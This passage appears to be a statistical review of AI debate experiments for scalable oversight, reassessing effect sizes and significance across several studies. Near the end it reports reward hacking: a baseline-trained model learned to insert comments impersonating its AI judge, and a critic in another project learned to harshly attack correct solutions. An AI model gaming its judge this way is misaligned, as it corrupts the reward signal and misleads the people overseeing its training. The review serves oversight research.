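Judge noise cannot explain a gap of 22 points. Each question's score is an average of verdicts, so it lies between 0 and 1. However erratic the judge is, the variance of such a score cannot exceed *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average. If results under the two protocols are unrelated, the standard error of the gap is therefore at most

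√[(0.76 × 0.24 + 0.54 × 0.46)/400] = 3.3 points

The gap between debate and consultancy is 6.7 times its standard error, and its 95% interval runs from about 16 to 28 points. In the worst case, the judge's correct answers after debate would overlap as much as possible with its wrong answers after consultancy. The standard error would then be 4.0 points, and the gap would still be significant. Some questions may share a story, but the result would lose significance only if this clustering multiplied the variance by almost 12. That would take about 12 questions per story, all with the same outcome.

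The gap is due more to the baseline than to chance. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50%, so GPT-4-Turbo, which scored 54%, could hardly tell honest consultants from dishonest ones.

In the student project *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming repeated the experiment for about $60 by running the published code on 40 questions with GPT-4 Turbo in every role. Fleming left out the step that selects the most persuasive of several arguments. The judge answered 33 questions correctly after debate, 16 with no help, 39 when the consultant defended the correct answer, and 13 when the consultant defended the wrong one.

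Fleming gives average consultancy accuracy as 57.5%, but these counts add up to 52 of 80, or 65%. This reduces debate's advantage over consultancy from 25 points to 17.5, with an interval from 3 to 32. The replication therefore confirms the direction of the original result but not its size. Debate's gain over no help is 42.5 points, with an interval from 23 to 62, which supports Fleming's prediction of at least 20. Interactive debate scored three questions out of 40 lower than ordinary debate, with a p-value of about 0.4. This difference is too small to interpret, although Fleming suggests that interaction helps only when debaters are more persuasive.

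Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks in 2024, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and consultant and up to four models as judges. They made about 5 million model calls but sampled only 128 questions per task, or 1,152 in all, so each question received over 4,000 calls on average. These calls covered different judges, protocols and settings, which broadened the study without making any one comparison on a task more precise.

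At 75% accuracy, with one verdict per question and no gain from pairing, the minimum detectable effect for one task is

2.80 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25/128) = 15 points

Pooling the five text tasks in which the judge sees everything the debaters see gives 640 questions and lowers this to 7 points. For the three tasks with a hidden text it is 9 points.

Most of the experiments ran each question twice, with a new debate each time and the order of the answers reversed. For the error bars, the researchers averaged the two results and counted the question once, so that repeats were not treated as new observations. Averaging also reduces noise from the transcript and the judge. If verdicts from two debates on the same question have a correlation of 0.38, as in the earlier variance example, the minimum detectable effects fall from 15 and 7 points to about 13 and 6.

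Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. If the two protocols were equally good, one or the other would win all nine about 0.4% of the time. The single task with images shows that 128 questions can leave a comparison unsettled. The main text describes consultancy as significantly worse than the other protocols on that task, but an appendix lists the task as the exception to the low p-values for debate against consultancy.

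Debate's advantage over consultancy may not hold for judges that already know most of the answers. Carro and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly after 78.9% of debates and 76.6% of consultancies, and concluded that debate does not outperform consultancy. The 2.4-point difference has an interval from −6 to +11 points without adjusting for clustering. An 8-point advantage, about the average found with human judges, would also fit these data.

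### Debate against the judge's own answer

On the five pooled tasks, where nothing is hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was more accurate after debates than when it answered directly (p = 0.037). The gain for Gemini Pro 1.0 was not significant (p = 0.1). Debate reduced the accuracy of both Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

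The p-values come from permutation tests. Shuffling the protocol labels across questions gives the precision of an unpaired test, while swapping them only within each question keeps the pairing and usually makes the test more sensitive.

With the unpaired standard error of 2.4 points, the two p-values correspond to gains of about 5 and 4 points. With pairing and Wang's rule of thumb for the variance, they correspond to about 3.6 and 2.8 points. Either way, the two judges benefited by nearly the same amount, though only one p-value was below 0.05. Kenton and colleagues consider these two judges the most informative about scalable oversight. Correcting for those two tests alone raises the smaller p-value to 0.074. Their summary, that the benefit is small or absent, fits the data well. If the true benefit were 3 points, an unpaired test would detect it about 24% of the time.

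Treating the five tasks as a sample of possible tasks adds uncertainty. If the effect of debate varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error would rise from 2.4 to 3.3 points, and the minimum detectable effect would rise to 9 points.

Carro and colleagues likewise compared answers given before and after each debate, using 100 subtopics with one debate for each order of the arguments. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = .044), which fits 168 and 179 correct verdicts out of 198, a net gain of 11. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = .068), which fits 162 and 150 out of 190.

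The number of verdicts that changed in each direction can be calculated from the published p-values. These include a Holm correction, which amounts to multiplying each raw p-value by a whole number. The counts below are those whose exact McNemar p-value, multiplied in this way, gives the published figure.

| Judge and protocol | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Exact p | Multiplier | Published p |
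|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, debate | 13 | 2 | 0.0074 | 6 | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 5 | .16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 5 | 17 | 0.017 | 4 | .068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 7 | 22 | 0.0081 | 5 | .041 |

All four match when the test treats every debate as a separate observation, so the tests for single judges almost certainly did not account for there being two debates on each subtopic.

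If GPT-5.2's changes in judgment nearly always came in pairs, one for each order, the evidence would amount to about seven subtopics against one. The exact p-value would be 0.07 before any correction for multiple tests. A correlation of only about 0.03 between the two orders would raise the corrected p-value above 0.05.

The contrast between the two judges is better supported than either result alone. Their changes differ by 11.9 points, with a standard error of 3.1. These are the two most extreme of the five proprietary judges, so a fair test has to correct for the ten possible pairs. With that correction, the p-value is about 0.001, or 0.07 if the two orders carry no separate information. Debate probably helps some judges and harms others on the same material.

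The result is much clearer for one small open-weight judge, Gemma-3-4B, whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about chance. Even if it judged about 200 debates, changed as many verdicts as those accuracies allow, and made every change in pairs, the fall would still be 2.9 standard errors.

In other tests, Carro and colleagues put a true or false general belief about the topic into the judge's instructions. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < .001). Most of the gain came from judges given the false belief, whose accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The initial 3.5% means that the instruction had almost dictated the first answer. These figures therefore measure how readily a model abandons a belief it was told to hold, not whether debate corrects a mistake the model made on its own.

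The proprietary judges ran at temperature zero and gave one verdict before and one after each debate, so their consistency was not measured. Yagubyan measured a flip rate of 2.8% on reruns of GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero. If GPT-5.2's verdicts changed at the same rate, five or six of its verdicts from before the debates would change, and as many from after them. The net gain of 11 would typically change by about three. The data also cannot show what effect a fresh debate with the arguments in the same order would have had.

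### Debate against a consultant who chooses its answer

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a baseline, open consultancy, on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One copy of a model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. In debate, a second copy acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

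They scored judges by *macro-F1*. The F1 score for the verdict "correct" is

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* counts correct solutions that the judge accepted, *FP* wrong ones that it accepted and *FN* correct ones that it rejected. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for the verdict "wrong". If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts everything, its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 scores are 0.82 and 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. Macro-F1 is not an average over items, so the simple standard error formula does not apply. The researchers instead redrew the set of problems 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time.

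| Expert and judge | Problems | Debate's gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 976, code | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 120, logic | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 120, logic | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 976, code | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 976, code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

The problem counts are for the full sets. Some comparisons used slightly fewer problems because they included only those with valid results under every protocol.

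The first three gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. The sizes of the two logic gains are less certain, because with 120 puzzles the minimum detectable effects are about 12 and 14 points. If the true gain were 7 points, a study of that size would yield a significant difference a third of the time, and those significant differences would average about 12 points.

The narrow interval for the first pair accounts only for variation in the choice of problems. The gains of 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt and 3.3 with a stronger judge both lie outside it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal attribute some of the original gap to a consultancy score that was too low. Their first prompt urged the judge to be sceptical, which made it reject many correct solutions.

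A second consultant was not an adequate substitute for the critic. For the first pair, showing the judge two independent consultants instead of one changed macro-F1 by +2.1 points (−1.5 to 5.6). For the weaker Qwen pair, it lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points (2.2 to 9.2). So the gain from debate on the first pair does not come simply from giving the judge more text to read.

Kenton and colleagues also studied experts who choose their side, and report that judges catch the expert's mistakes much more often in debate than in consultancy. This finding depends on the questions that the expert got wrong, which were 12% of those with a hidden text (about 46 questions), 16% of the other text questions (about 102) and 29% of those with images (about 37). At accuracies near 50%, the minimum detectable differences for these groups are about 29, 20 and 33 percentage points respectively, so only very large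 gaps can be detected reliably.

### Changes that seemed to make no difference

Kenton and colleagues found little effect on accuracy when they cut the number of rounds from three to one, used the debater's first argument instead of the best of four, or gave the judge six worked examples. Letting debaters speak in turn instead of simultaneously also made no significant difference.

If the observed difference were zero, the interval would run from −5 to +5 points on the five pooled tasks, −6 to +6 on the tasks with a hidden text and −11 to +11 on the task with images. Khan and colleagues gained about four points from majority voting, and a comparison on the pooled tasks would fail to detect an improvement of that size more than half the time. These results rule out large effects, so a designer choosing between one round and three can reasonably choose one to save compute. They do not establish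 that extra rounds are useless, particularly for debaters trained to use them.

Elasky and colleagues found no gain for two of the pairs, and these null results are more informative because each comparison used nearly a thousand problems. They calculated minimum detectable effects of 3.3 and 4.6 points and described the results as showing no gain larger than about 3 to 5 points. The interval for the Qwen pair has an upper limit of 3.1 points, which rules out a 5-point benefit with that judge and prompt.

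They also compared full debates with debates that stopped after the critic's opening statement. For the three pairs that benefited, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, and with so few disagreements a paired comparison is precise. The minimum detectable difference in accuracy is at most 2.2 points for the 976 programming problems and 6.3 points for the 120 puzzles. The later rounds added almost nothing on the programming problems, but they could have added a few points on the puzzles without being detected.

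Reading the debates that a judge got wrong can show whether the causes of error differ between tasks. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 such debates for their strongest judge. In a logical reasoning task, 11 of 12 errors came from the judge's own faulty logic, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. In a test of common misconceptions, 6 of 12 came from ambiguous questions, which is closer to a problem with the answer key. The confidence intervals for these shares are wide, about 65% to 99% and 25% to 75%. Even so, a change that improved the judge's logic might help on the first task but not the second, and averaging the two would then give a small effect that describes neither task.

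### Trends across a handful of models

Some of the most interesting claims in this literature are about models in general, so the strength of the evidence depends on the number of models tested and hardly at all on the number of questions. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. They measured persuasiveness in a tournament of 20 debaters, all built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision, and the underlying model was the strongest predictor of persuasiveness. If only the four underlying models are counted, their rankings by persuasiveness and by judge accuracy would match by chance once in 24 times. Increasing the selection within one model gives better evidence, because it changes persuasiveness while keeping the model the same. Kenton and colleagues repeated the analysis with five debaters built from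 four models and found a weaker trend, which was clearer on tasks where the judge could not see the text.

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Some of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose the judge believes a fixed 95% of honest consultants and a varying share *w* of dishonest ones. The consultants' average win rate is (0.95 + *w*)/2, and the judge's accuracy is (0.95 + 1 − *w*)/2. The two add up to 1.45 whatever *w* is, so each percentage point added to the win rate lowers accuracy by one point. The empirical finding is that the extra persuasiveness mostly helped dishonest consultants. Honest ones may have had little room to improve.

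Elasky and colleagues propose that, for debate to help, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In one programming task, the solution had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. The judge accepted the program when shown only the proposer's side. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found that the sum had to be at least 5, and rejected the program. In another task, a critic correctly reported that a program failed for *n* = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection, citing a special case that the program did not contain.

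gpt-oss-20B did its own verification in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy and 31% after debate, in samples of 51 to 89 verdicts. It is much less certain that this difference explains which pairs benefit. The critic's advantage separates the three pairs that gained from the two that did not, but an unrelated property would rank all three above the other two one time in ten. The researchers also considered the judge's general ability and the difference between a model's skill at checking and at solving, and neither predicted the split. With three unrelated candidates, the chance that at least one would separate the pairs is about 27%. The researchers therefore present the rule as a hypothesis, which the mechanism makes plausible. Testing it would take more pairs of models, and more problems per pair would not help.

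### Judging research without an answer key

Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans.

The best model's 60% agreement is about 55 cases out of 92. A model that guessed would land at least that far from half, in either direction, with probability 0.08, and the interval around the result runs from 50% to 69%. The smallest score that differs significantly from guessing is 56. For 80% power, a model's true agreement would have to be about 64%. Picking the best of several models also makes a high score more likely by chance. If ten models had guessed independently, at least one would have reached 55 about a third of the time. The best model does fall short of the estimated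 human rate of 77%, which lies well outside the interval.

*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. On 92 pairs, a score is significantly below chance only if it is 36 correct (39%) or lower. A drop from 60% to 50% would not show that newer models judge research worse, because the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of 7.4 points if they disagree on half the pairs. An experiment using such pairs to test whether debate improves a judge would need several hundred of them to detect a 10-point gain.

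### When the training run is the observation

The original debate proposal is a training method that uses the judge's verdicts as rewards for reinforcement learning. A model trained this way may learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of giving better answers, a problem called *reward hacking*.

Each training run depends on chance, including the order of the questions and the answers that the model happens to try. A trick that earns a reward early becomes more frequent, earns more rewards and can dominate the model's answers. The same trick may never appear in another run with the same settings. All the test answers from one trained model share this history, just as questions about one story share a text. Testing a model on thousands of questions can measure its performance precisely, but not how much the next run would differ. The sample size for a claim that debate training works better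 than another method is therefore the number of training runs.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems itself. In the baseline, the judge read only the model's solution. In debate, it also read a critique by the same model, and the model received a higher reward for the critique when the judge rejected the solution. The reward was the average of eight verdicts the judge gave on each answer.

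The baseline model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Under debate, the judge's verdicts remained about as correlated with the truth as before, and accuracy held near its peak. At their best, debate-trained models solved 74.7% of the test problems and baseline models solved 72.6%. Models trained on the true answers solved 77.3%.

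These results come from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers. The baseline runs differed only in random seed, while the debate runs used three word limits for the critique and one alternative prompt. To compare peak accuracy, the researchers pooled the test answers within each group and calculated a 99.87% probability that debate was better. Their published intervals correspond to treating about 6,600 debate answers and 9,600 baseline answers as independent.

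Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge that treating several answers to one question as independent makes the probability too high, because the answers are related. With eight answers per question and a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be 2.4 times as large and the probability would fall to 97.5%, which is comparable to p = 0.05. They suggest averaging the answers to each question, which would fix this problem but still ignore the variation between runs.

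The 2.1-point difference would be significant in a *t*-test with one number per run only if the standard deviation among runs of the same kind were below about 1.1 points. With three runs against four, the test has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 2.7 times the standard deviation among such runs. The claim that debate recovers 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers has even weaker support, because the upper end of that gap comes from one run. Moving that run's accuracy to either end of its interval changes the figure to 34% or 66%.

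The evidence about reward hacking is stronger, because the two groups behaved so differently. But even if all three baseline runs collapsed and all four debate runs held steady, a two-sided permutation test would give p = 2/35, or 0.057, because there are 35 ways to choose three runs out of seven. That is the smallest p-value possible with this split, so no result could reach 0.05. One more baseline run would lower the minimum to 2/70, or 0.029.

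Debate and the baseline used different training settings, and more runs would not remove that difference. The learning rate was four times lower in debate, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Both slow down learning, which might delay reward hacking. A baseline trained for longer at the same lower rate would separate the effect of slower learning from the effect of the critic.

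A concurrent project that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues discuss had a similar design but used smaller models and easier problems. With the weaker of two judges, debate training raised accuracy more than training with a single expert. But the critic learned to attack correct solutions in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected them. That project thus reports that debate produces reward hacking, while Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that debate reduces it. Their own critic dominated in early tests without a word limit, so the rules of the debate may explain the disagreement. Chance could also have contributed, because the concurrent project reported only one random seed for each protocol.

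### Large, uncertain and undetectable effects

The table groups the main results by how well they hold up under these calculations. Differences are in percentage points of accuracy, except those from Elasky and colleagues in the first two groups, which are in macro-F1. A result is "uncertain" if its size or direction could easily change in a repeat of the study. "Undetectable" means the study would probably have missed any effect smaller than the one in the last column.

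| | Comparison | Difference | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Khan and colleagues, debate and consultancy | +22 | 9 |
| Large | Kenton and colleagues (2024), debate and consultancy | Debate ahead on all nine tasks | 15 for one task, 7 for five |
| Large | Elasky and colleagues, larger Qwen pair | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt | 5 |
| Large | Carro and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B before and after debate | −25 | 24 at worst |
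| Uncertain | Fleming, debate and consultancy | +17.5 | 20 |
| Uncertain | Elasky and colleagues, logic puzzles | +14.0 and +15.7 | 12 and 14 |
| Uncertain | Kenton and colleagues (2024), debate and direct answering | About +5 and +4 for two judges | 7 |
| Uncertain | Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 before and after debate | +5.6 | 5 to 8 |
| Uncertain | Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 before and after debate | −6.3 | 7 to 10 |
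| Uncertain | Baig, Joren and Benton, best model and guessing | +10 | 14 |
| Uncertain | Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, peak accuracy after training | +2.1 | 2.7 standard deviations between runs |
| Undetectable | Kenton and colleagues (2024), changes to the setup | Not significant | 7 for five tasks |
| Undetectable | Elasky and colleagues, later rounds on logic puzzles | Not significant | Up to 6 |
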